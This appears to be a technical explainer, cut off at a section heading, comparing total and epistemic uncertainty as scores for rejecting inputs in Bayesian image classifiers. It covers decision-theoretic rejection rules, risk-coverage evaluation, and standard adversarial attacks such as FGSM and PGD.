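# Total or epistemic uncertainty as the basis for rejecting inputs in Bayesian classifiers under attack

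## What are total and epistemic uncertainty, and how does a classifier reject an input?

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a scanned digit to one of ten numerals. Most classification today uses neural networks, which output a probability for each class. A Bayesian classifier also has a probability distribution over the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so its predictions reflect uncertainty about both the parameters and the label. Engineers can use that uncertainty to decide when the classifier should give no answer. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, mention a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain ones to a person.

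Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the final prediction, whatever its cause. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing the right parameters, and more training data would shrink it. The remainder, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin. However many flips a model is trained on, its best prediction for the next one is still a 50% chance of heads.

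A rejection rule can use total uncertainty or only its epistemic part. Researchers came to dispute this choice for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Smith and Gal presented epistemic uncertainty as an effective signal of such tampering and gave reasons why total uncertainty should do worse. Six years later, in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined this and similar evidence, attributed the favourable results to implementation errors, and found that simple attacks defeat Bayesian classifiers.

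### From one network to a distribution over networks

A network with parameters θ takes an input x and outputs p(y | x, θ), the probability of each class label y. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Ordinary training searches for a single θ that fits the training data D well and ignores every other setting that would have fitted D about as well.

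The largest softmax probability is an unreliable measure of a network's confidence, as Gal and Ghahramani show with a sketch of a two-class problem. The training data constrain the fitted function only near the training points. Far from them, the function extrapolates, its raw score grows large, and the softmax turns that score into a probability of 1. Other functions that fit the training data would extrapolate differently, but a single network does not represent them.

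Bayesian inference keeps them in play. It starts from a prior p(θ), which spreads probability over parameter settings before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule to the posterior p(θ | D), which is proportional to p(D | θ) × p(θ). A setting gets weight if it was plausible beforehand and if it makes the observed labels likely. To predict, the classifier averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

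The integral runs over all parameter settings and can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so the sum on the right approximates it with M posterior samples, θ₁ to θ_M. Each sample defines a complete network. The classifier runs all M networks on the same x, averages their class probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest average.

Drawing those samples is the hard part, and methods differ widely in how much computation they need and how closely they approximate the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout needs the least computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the input through the network several times, and treat each randomly thinned network as one sample from an approximate posterior. Any network that already uses dropout can do this without retraining.

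Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gives each weight a bell curve with its own mean and width, which doubles the number of parameters. It trains both by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Feng and colleagues also test a newer variant, function-space variational inference, which frames the search in terms of the functions a network computes rather than its weights.

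Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the true posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its positions as samples. If it runs long enough, these samples come from the true posterior, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work for a 20-layer image network over 512 specialised processors, and report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offer HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and don't suggest deploying it.

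A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained independently from a different random starting point. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a non-Bayesian alternative, and recommended using five networks. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions are closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference predictions are, which gives some support to treating the members as rough posterior samples.

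How the samples are produced directly affects epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), reports that dropout and variational samples tend to cluster around one good solution, while independently trained networks settle in different ones. Epistemic uncertainty measures how much the samples disagree, so it is low when they are near-copies of one network.

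### Splitting the uncertainty of a prediction

Entropy condenses a set of class probabilities into one number. For probabilities p₁ to p_C over C classes it is

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A prediction that gives one class probability 1 has zero entropy. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, reaching 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten.

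For a Bayesian classifier there are two places to apply this formula, before the averaging or after it, and the gap between the results is the epistemic uncertainty:

H( p(y | x, D) ) = E( H( p(y | x, θ) ) ) + I(y; θ | x, D)

The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or predictive entropy, and it measures total uncertainty. On the right, E stands for an average over the posterior. The term E( H( p(y | x, θ) ) ) therefore takes the entropy of each network's own prediction and averages those entropies; this expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, I(y; θ | x, D), is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, given the input and the training data, and it measures epistemic uncertainty. In practice a program computes it by subtraction from M posterior samples:

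epistemic ≈ H( (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ) ) − (1/M) Σ H( p(y | x, θₘ) )

Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus the samples' expected entropy. It is zero if all the samples output the same probabilities. If they differ, it is positive, because the averaged probabilities have higher entropy than the samples have on average. It cannot exceed total uncertainty, because expected entropy is never negative. So a classifier with low total uncertainty about an input must also have low epistemic uncertainty about it, as Smith and Gal point out, but total uncertainty can be high even when epistemic uncertainty is low.

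Mutual information is the number of bits that learning one quantity would, on average, reveal about another. It is symmetric, so learning the label would reveal as much about the parameters as learning the parameters would reveal about the label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses this symmetry in active learning, where a system chooses which unlabelled input a person should label next. The goal is to find the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Computing this reduction directly requires the entropy of a distribution over a huge parameter space, plus a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. Computing the same quantity from the entropies of the label predictions requires only a handful of labels and the current posterior. The value is high when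 the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings make confident predictions that disagree, hence the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, usually shortened to BALD.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used the same equation to split total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. One of their tests used a wavy curve whose noise varied along its length, with 750 training points concentrated in three clusters and sparse in between. Epistemic uncertainty rose where points were scarce. Total uncertainty did not single out those regions because it also included the noise.

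Both groups wanted to know which data to collect. Leaving out aleatoric uncertainty makes sense for that purpose, because one more coin flip teaches a model nothing it can use. But aleatoric uncertainty matters when a classifier must decide whether to answer, because it will often get a question like a coin flip wrong. Decision theory is relevant to which measure should govern that choice. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a fixed property of the data, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

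### Three inputs, two thresholds

The measures can differ even in a two-class problem with only two posterior samples. With two classes, entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. The table shows three inputs, with uncertainties in bits.

| Input | Probability of class 1 from each sample | Averaged probability | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
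| Ambiguous | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Confident agreement | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

In the disagreement row, the two samples average to (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5, and h(0.5) is 1 bit. Each sample is nearly certain, so h(0.99) and h(0.01) are both 0.08 bits. Subtracting 0.08 from 1 leaves 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The average is also 0.5 in the ambiguous row, but each sample is 0.5 too, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

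Suppose a classifier rejects any input whose total uncertainty exceeds 0.5 bits. It rejects the ambiguous input and the one on which the samples disagree, and answers the third. With the same threshold on epistemic uncertainty, it rejects only the input on which the samples disagree. It answers the ambiguous input, and if the samples' 50/50 prediction for that input is accurate, half of such answers will be wrong.

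A stricter epistemic threshold does not help. At a threshold of 0.002 bits, the rule also rejects the input on which both samples agree with at least 97% confidence, but it still accepts the coin flip because its epistemic uncertainty is exactly zero. On these three inputs, total uncertainty better predicts which answers will be right.

But total uncertainty is 1 bit for both the ambiguous input and the disagreement, so no threshold on it can separate them. The epistemic part does distinguish an input that is simply hard, like a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, from one in a region where training never settled what the network should do.

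Neither measure helps with a fourth kind of input, on which both samples assign probability 0.99 to the wrong class. Total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and epistemic uncertainty is zero, both lower than for the input that the classifier got right with confidence. Uncertainty scores reflect how spread out the samples' predictions are, and those predictions can agree closely on the wrong class.

### The rejection rule and what it costs

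The classifier compares a score s(x) with a threshold τ. It outputs its prediction if s(x) is at most τ and a special "reject" symbol if s(x) is higher. Researchers call this selective prediction, selective classification or classification with a reject option. Feng and colleagues use total uncertainty as the score in their rule for Bayesian networks, but mutual information can replace it without changing the rest of the rule.

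Any classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, so error is only informative alongside coverage. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines coverage as the probability that the rule does not reject a random input. On a test set, this is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. The selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs, which equals the error rate on those inputs if each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer has a loss of 0.

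Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong. If a threshold rejects 200 inputs, including 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain in 800 answers. Coverage falls to 80%, and the error rate drops from 10% to 5%. A score unrelated to the errors would catch about 20 of them in 200 rejections, leaving the error rate at about 10%. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors highest, so rejecting only those inputs would leave no errors at 90% coverage.

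Moving the threshold from lenient to strict traces the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on answered inputs against coverage. The lower the curve, the better the score ranks errors above correct answers. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number.

The best point on the curve depends on the application, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose it. A hospital might set the highest error rate it can tolerate and maximize coverage at that rate. A firm with staff to review a tenth of all cases would fix coverage at 90% and minimize the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the first approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guaranteed an error rate of 2%, with probability 99.9%, while classifying almost 60% of the test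 images. They counted an error when the right class was not among the network's five best guesses.

Comparisons between total and epistemic uncertainty should also hold coverage fixed. In a two-class problem, half a bit is a middling value for total uncertainty but a very high one for epistemic uncertainty, so using the same threshold for both leads to different rejection rates. The risk-coverage curve avoids this problem because it depends only on how a score ranks the inputs.

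All of this assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out data on which engineers choose τ. An attacker's inputs do not, so the coverage and error rate that engineers measure on the held-out data may not carry over to them.

### Wrong answers and tampered inputs

People may reject uncertain inputs to avoid wrong answers or to catch someone interfering with the system. These aims overlap enough to be easily confused, but they call for different behaviour even on common inputs.

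Rejecting a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 is good policy if the aim is accuracy, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to detect tampering. Smith and Gal object to total uncertainty for this reason. Ambiguous images have high predictive entropy, so they trigger the detector even though they are clearly not adversarial. Conversely, an attacker may alter an image that the classifier still labels correctly. A security team would like to know about that image, but someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to reject it. In a successful attack, the input is both tampered with and misclassified, so a good score for either purpose should reject it.

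The risk-coverage curve measures how well rejection removes wrong answers. For detecting tampering, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of adversarial inputs that a threshold catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags, for every threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. If three ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two adversarial inputs score 0.5 and 0.9, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that adversarial inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than ordinary ones.

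The AUROC does not reflect whether the classifier's answers are right or how rare attacks are. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a threshold that catches 90% of adversarial inputs and flags 5% of ordinary ones raises about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

In the dispute over epistemic uncertainty, Smith and Gal asked whether a score identifies an input as adversarial, while Feng and colleagues measure the accuracy of the answers that remain after rejection, over a range of thresholds. A score could do well on one test and poorly on the other, so the figures can't be compared directly.

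### How an attacker finds an adversarial input

An attack needs a limit, or the task becomes trivial: anyone can fool a digit classifier by replacing a 3 with a 7. The usual limit for images is a maximum change per pixel, which papers write as ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in one line. Among all changes δ within the limit, find the one that maximises the loss:

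maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

L is the loss function that training minimises by adjusting θ. It is typically the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The attack keeps θ fixed and changes the image to increase L.

Solving this directly requires white-box access, in which the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Without it, the attacker must query the classifier, or attack a substitute network and hope the result transfers. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on networks they had trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten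 digits, accuracy was above 89% and above 95%, respectively.

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The formula keeps only its sign, so each pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be exactly optimal if the loss were a linear function of the image, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for it to work. They explained that in a linear model with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for an image even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

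In their tests with ε at 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%, and the average probability on the wrong label was 96.6%. These were single networks, and their softmax output was almost no help in detecting the errors.

FGSM is fast but crude, since it takes one large step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes many small steps and clips the result to the same limit ε. Mądry and colleagues treat this as projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit. It moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and if any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, it moves that pixel back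 to the limit. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats, typically for 10, 20 or 40 steps, so it can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM would overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Smith and Gal used, is a close variant.

No one can be sure that such a search has found the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers, so they conjectured that an attack relying on gradients alone would not do much better. This assumes that the gradients are informative. If they are zero or close to it, the search stalls, and a classifier can look robust even though adversarial inputs lie well within the limit.

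An attacker must also decide which prediction to attack in a Bayesian classifier, since there are M networks instead of one. Feng and colleagues recommend using the loss computed on the averaged prediction, which determines the classifier's answer. Some studies instead average the gradients of the individual networks' losses, which makes the attack weaker for the usual convex loss functions.

FGSM and PGD in these standard forms only increase the loss on the true label. Their objective has no term for total or epistemic uncertainty, so any change in either score is a side effect of increasing that loss. An adaptive attack includes the rejection rule in its objective and searches for a misclassified input with an uncertainty score below τ.

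## Which uncertainty should decide rejection in theory?

Which uncertainty should decide depends on the loss from each rejection and the purpose of rejecting. Total uncertainty should decide if every rejection incurs the same loss and the aim is a low expected loss, while epistemic uncertainty should decide if only avoidable losses count. Neither is the best score for telling tampered inputs from ordinary ones. All three results assume probabilities that a classifier under attack does not have.

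### A fixed cost for every rejection

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule for rejection in 1970. Suppose a clinic's classifier reads scans. A wrong answer costs €1,000, a right one costs nothing, and sending the scan to a specialist costs €200. If the classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong about a scan, answering costs €300 on average, so the specialist is cheaper. At a 10% chance, answering costs €100 on average, so the classifier should answer. The break-even point is a 20% chance of error, which is the cost of the specialist divided by the cost of a wrong answer.

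The general form, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set it out, allows any loss ℓ(ŷ, y) for answering ŷ when the label is y. The conditional risk of an answer is its expected loss on that input:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) ℓ(ŷ, y)

The sum runs over the classes, and the best answer is the ŷ that minimizes it. Each input adds r(x) to the expected loss if the classifier answers and a fixed loss c if it rejects. The decision about one input does not affect the loss on any other, so the expected loss is lowest when the classifier rejects exactly the inputs with r(x) above c.

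Under 0/1 loss, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the conditional risk is one minus the probability of the most likely class. The clinic's c is 0.2, so its classifier should answer when that probability exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 0.88 and at 0.96, so the classifier does not need the exact probability.

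Rejections are often hard to weigh against errors, for instance when errors harm patients and rejections take up staff time. An engineer can instead limit the error rate or fix the coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule in both cases is still a threshold on conditional risk, and that this holds for any fixed classifier, not only the best one. Only the threshold changes, and it can be well above the error limit. Suppose half the inputs carry no risk, the other half carry a 10% risk, and the limit is 2%. The threshold is then 10%, because the classifier can answer all the easy inputs and a random quarter of the hard ones with an average risk of exactly 2%.

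A Bayesian learner does not know p(y | x). It has the averaged prediction p(y | x, D), and putting that into the formula gives its own expected loss, which is total uncertainty:

T(x) = Σ p(y | x, D) ℓ(ŷ, y)

Under 0/1 loss, the expected loss of the best prediction is one minus the highest averaged class probability. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label, it is the predictive entropy. These two scores rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but may not when there are more. An input with averaged probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a 50% chance of error and an entropy of 1 bit. An input with probabilities of 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 has a 44% chance of error and an entropy of 1.43 bits. If the goal is to minimize errors, the classifier should reject the first input before the second, but predictive entropy reverses that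 order.

The expected loss depends only on the average of the posterior samples' predictions, so disagreement among the samples does not separately affect the decision. Chow's rule therefore treats the ambiguous input the same way as the input on which the samples disagree in the earlier two-sample table.

### Charging only for avoidable loss

No predictor can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so it may seem unfair to hold those errors against a classifier. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, replace the loss with the regret, which is the classifier's loss minus the loss of the best predictor that knows the true parameters θ. A rejection has a fixed cost δ. The expected regret at an input, given the training data, is

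E(x) = average of [ ℓ(ŷ, y) − ℓ(ŷ_θ, y) ]

where ŷ is the classifier's answer, ŷ_θ is the best answer for someone who knows θ, and the average runs over the posterior for θ and the labels y that each θ makes likely. Their theorem is that the expected cost is lowest when the classifier gives its usual Bayesian answer if E(x) is at most δ and rejects otherwise.

The proof has two steps. First, with the set of rejected inputs fixed, the subtracted term does not depend on the classifier's answer, so the answer with the least expected regret also has the least expected loss. Second, with the answers fixed, each input adds E(x) if the classifier answers and δ if it rejects, so the classifier should choose whichever adds less, as in Chow's argument. Total uncertainty T(x) exceeds E(x) by the expected loss of the predictor that knows θ, which is the aleatoric part.

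Adding the loss of the informed predictor, the best possible one, to both answering and rejecting does not change which option has the lower loss. Answering then incurs the ordinary loss, and rejecting incurs δ plus the informed predictor's loss. The epistemic rule is therefore right when rejected inputs go to an ideal expert who charges a fee and still can't predict random outcomes. For example, referring a scan that would be ambiguous to anyone adds the fee without improving the odds of a correct diagnosis. Total uncertainty is right when rejection incurs a fixed loss and no further prediction follows, as when a machine scraps a doubtful part.

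The two uncertainties take a different form for each loss:

| Loss | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (for numerical labels) | Variance of the label under the averaged prediction | Variance of the predicted mean across posterior samples |
| 0/1 loss | One minus the highest averaged class probability | Average of each sample's highest class probability, minus the highest averaged one |
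| Log loss | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |

Under log loss, the regret for a given θ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that θ's prediction to the averaged one. The posterior average of these divergences is the mutual information, which is why it appears in the last row. This justifies the usual epistemic score in terms of decisions, but only under log loss.

Under 0/1 loss the score can be quite different. Suppose one sample gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.51. Mutual information is 0.27 bits, which is substantial for two classes. The 0/1 regret is zero because class 1 is more likely under both samples, so learning which is right would not change the prediction. If the samples give 0.99 and 0.01, the regret is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Rejecting on mutual information and then counting errors means using a score that is optimal for a different loss.

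A few years earlier, *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) treated epistemic uncertainty as regret, defining it as the gap between the lowest expected loss a learner can reach from data and the lowest it could reach if it knew the parameters. Under log loss, this gap equals the mutual information, which also gives upper bounds on the gap for many other losses. With n training examples and d parameters, those bounds shrink in proportion to d/n or its square root, depending on the loss, while aleatoric uncertainty remains however large n becomes.

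*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a related non-Bayesian method. It discards candidate functions with higher training error than the best one and answers only where all the remaining functions agree. The resulting classifier is "pointwise-competitive", meaning that wherever it answers, it gives the same label as the best function in the class. It therefore has no regret relative to that function, though noise can still make the label wrong.

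### Noise that varies across inputs

Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a linear regression. Inputs x follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is 0.5x + 1 plus noise. The noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², so it rises from 1.54 at x = −2 to 2.66 at 0 and 4.1 at 2. The learner is given this formula but must estimate the slope and intercept from ten training points. Under squared loss, its total uncertainty is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of its predicted mean.

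The total rule uses a rejection penalty of 2. The noise variance alone exceeds 2 for x above about −1.1, where 87% of inputs lie, so the total rule rejects all of those inputs, including the ones in the middle of the training data. More data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty in the middle is only about 0.3, roughly the noise variance divided by the ten training points, and it grows with distance from the data. With a penalty of 1, the epistemic rule makes predictions in the middle, where its estimate of the line is good, and rejects inputs far from the training points.

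They also ran 3,000 simulated trials at each of several training-set sizes, with a cubic curve in place of the line. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret, averaged over coverage, at every size. With few training points, the total rule was almost as good because most of the total uncertainty was epistemic. As the data grew, noise dominated and the total rule converged to a rule based on aleatoric uncertainty alone. However, the epistemic rule is designed to minimise regret, and the learner's model was correct by construction. The trials confirm the theorem, but they don't show that the rule prevents more errors.

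### Limits on both risk and regret

An engineer may care about both quantities. A hospital could cap the overall error rate for its patients' sake and also cap the avoidable errors, for which it might be liable. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, ask which inputs a classifier should answer to maximise coverage when its average risk and its average regret on answered inputs each have a limit. They prove that the optimal rule is a threshold on

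(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x)

where A(x) and E(x) are the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 the score is half the total uncertainty, which ranks inputs exactly as total uncertainty does. At λ = 1 it is epistemic uncertainty alone.

The proof assigns a penalty a to each unit of risk and b to each unit of regret, on a scale where answering one more input is worth 1. If a limit does not bind, its penalty is zero. Since risk is the sum of both uncertainties, answering x is worthwhile if a · (A + E) + b · E is less than 1. The left side equals a · A + (a + b) · E, and dividing it by 2a + b makes the weights add up to one, with weight λ = (a + b)/(2a + b) on epistemic uncertainty. If only the risk limit binds, b is zero and λ is 1/2. If only the regret limit binds, a is zero and λ is 1. Equal penalties give λ = 2/3, so epistemic uncertainty counts twice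 as much as aleatoric.

Epistemic uncertainty never gets less weight than aleatoric, because regret is part of risk and both limits therefore constrain it, so no pair of limits justifies rejecting on aleatoric uncertainty alone. The theorem also requires that exact ties in the score have probability zero. This condition fails under 0/1 loss, because regret is exactly zero wherever the classifier picks the truly most likely class. An optimal rule may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

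Paplhám and colleagues give two images on which the ends of the range disagree. The uncertainties are in nats, under log loss.

| Image | True probability of "cat" | Classifier's probability of "cat" | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the classifier must reject one image, the total rule rejects the ambiguous one. The remaining risk is 0.60 nats, all of it avoidable. The epistemic rule rejects the clear image, which leaves a higher risk of 0.69 nats but no regret. For intermediate values of λ, the ambiguous image scores 0.69 × (1 − λ) and the clear one 0.60 × λ. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.54, so even a modest weight on regret reverses it here. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice, since true risk and regret ranked inputs similarly on most of the datasets Paplhám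 and colleagues tested.

The loss matters here too. If it counts only errors, the classifier is certain to be right about the clear image, because it still picks "cat". The risk and regret are then both zero, so neither rule gives a reason to reject the image.

### Telling two populations apart

A detector of tampering should flag as many tampered inputs as possible without raising too many false alarms. The best way to spend a fixed allowance of false alarms is on the inputs that yield the most catches per false alarm, which are those with the highest ratio

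p(x | tampered) / p(x | clean)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no other score catches more tampered inputs at any false-alarm rate, so none has a higher AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues apply the lemma to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. The same mathematics applies to detecting tampered inputs.

The ratio of an input's probability under attack to its probability in clean data does not involve labels, losses or the classifier. Suppose a faint speckle appears in half of all tampered images and in one clean image in a thousand. The ratio is 500, so a detector should flag speckled images even if the classifier labels them all correctly with justified confidence. Epistemic uncertainty can partly stand in for the ratio because it tends to be high where clean training data are scarce. But unlike the ratio, it shrinks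 towards zero as the training set grows.

Paplhám and colleagues tested how far the goals diverge on a one-dimensional regression problem where they could calculate every optimal score exactly. The true curve oscillates quickly at one end, the noise is large at the other, and the training data have a gap in between. Each rule rejected the 20% of inputs with its highest scores. The rules for risk and regret shared about two-fifths of their rejected inputs. The rule for risk and the density ratio shared almost none, because the rule for risk rejected inputs at the noisy end and the density ratio rejected inputs in the gap.

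This goal is harder to reach under attack because the ratio is defined only for a particular population of tampered inputs, and the attacker chooses that population, possibly after studying the detector. A score that is optimal against one attack is therefore not guaranteed to work well against another.

### From the theorems to an attacked image

Chow's rule and the results on regret do not deal with attackers, so applying them to adversarial inputs is an inference. A typical attack changes an image too little to make people unsure what it shows. If everyone still sees a cat, the true probability of "cat" is close to 1 and there is almost no true aleatoric uncertainty, so nearly all the classifier's risk on that image is regret. By contrast, if a clean scrawl could equally be a 1 or a 7 and the classifier reports even odds, it has a high risk but no regret.

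True epistemic uncertainty would therefore separate successful attacks from ambiguous clean images, while true total uncertainty might not. For example, if a scrawl could equally be any of four digits and the classifier correctly gives each a probability of 0.25, the log-loss risk is 1.39 nats, all aleatoric. An attacked image on which the classifier still gives the true class a probability of 0.3 has a risk of 1.20 nats, all epistemic. The scrawl has the higher total uncertainty, but its epistemic uncertainty is zero, so only epistemic uncertainty ranks the attack above it.

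This advantage is limited. Under 0/1 loss, the classifier is certain to be wrong about the attacked image and has a 75% chance of being wrong about the scrawl, so true total uncertainty also ranks the attacked image higher. True epistemic uncertainty would find avoidable mistakes whatever their cause, rather than tampering in particular. A clean image of an unmistakable cat that the classifier calls a dog has as much true regret as an attacked image, while a tampered image that the classifier still labels correctly and confidently has almost none.

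### True regret and estimated regret

A deployed classifier can't compute its realised regret, which depends on the true label probabilities. It can only compute an expected regret, by treating each posterior sample in turn as the truth and averaging the resulting regrets. Paplhám and colleagues distinguish these two quantities, and mutual information is the expected regret. The two can differ widely, as in the earlier example where both samples give the wrong class a probability of 0.99. The expected regret there is zero, but the realised regret is 4.61 nats if the true class is certain.

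The expected regret is a sound forecast if the model family contains the true labelling process, the samples come from the exact posterior, and the choice of input does not depend on where the classifier errs. If the family is wrong, the realised regret includes an error that no posterior sample reflects. An attacker deliberately violates the third condition. Suppose the posterior correctly gives each of 500 possible changes to an image a 1% chance of causing a confident mistake. Someone who picks a change blindly will rarely cause a mistake, but an attacker who knows the right label can check all 500 and expect to find five that work. So even exact Bayesian inference with a correct model does not make a low score trustworthy on an input that an attacker has selected.

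Errors in the estimated class probabilities undermine Chow's rule even without an attack. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, consider two overlapping classes where the estimated probability is too high for one and too low for the other. The classifier then answers some inputs it should reject and rejects some it should answer. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, so no single threshold is optimal. They propose a separate threshold for each class. On 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland, separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and rejection than Chow's rule. However, they tuned the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to tune.

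Theorists have proved guarantees against an attacker, but only under strong assumptions. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that receives inputs one at a time, some of them inserted by an adversary. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and every ordinary input it rejects, but not for rejecting inserted inputs. The labels have no noise, and the learner sees the correct label after each round. If it also knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

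A simple case shows why rejection helps. A learner classifies numbers between 0 and 1 as above or below an unknown cut-off. The labels so far place the cut-off in the gap between the highest number labelled "below" and the lowest labelled "above". A learner that rejects everything in the gap never makes a mistake. The adversary can keep inserting numbers there, but rejecting them carries no penalty, and each label narrows the gap. On average, fewer than 20 of the first 10,000 ordinary inputs fall inside it. If the learner had to answer every time, the adversary could cause any number of mistakes.

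This learner rejects inputs based only on epistemic uncertainty, which is the only kind present when labels are noise-free. Its guarantee comes from tracking every cut-off that fits the data. A Bayesian neural network with a few posterior samples covers only a tiny fraction of the networks that fit its training data, so an attacker can look for inputs on which the sampled networks agree on a wrong label.

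## Which one rejects errors better when no one is attacking?

In comparisons on random forests and image classifiers, total uncertainty rejects errors better than epistemic uncertainty when the data is untampered. On the one image set where researchers could measure regret (avoidable loss) and compared all the scores, total uncertainty was usually better at finding that too, although epistemic uncertainty is meant for that purpose. Epistemic uncertainty could in theory be better at avoiding regret, but so far it has clearly been better only in simulations.

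### Why the score should match the loss

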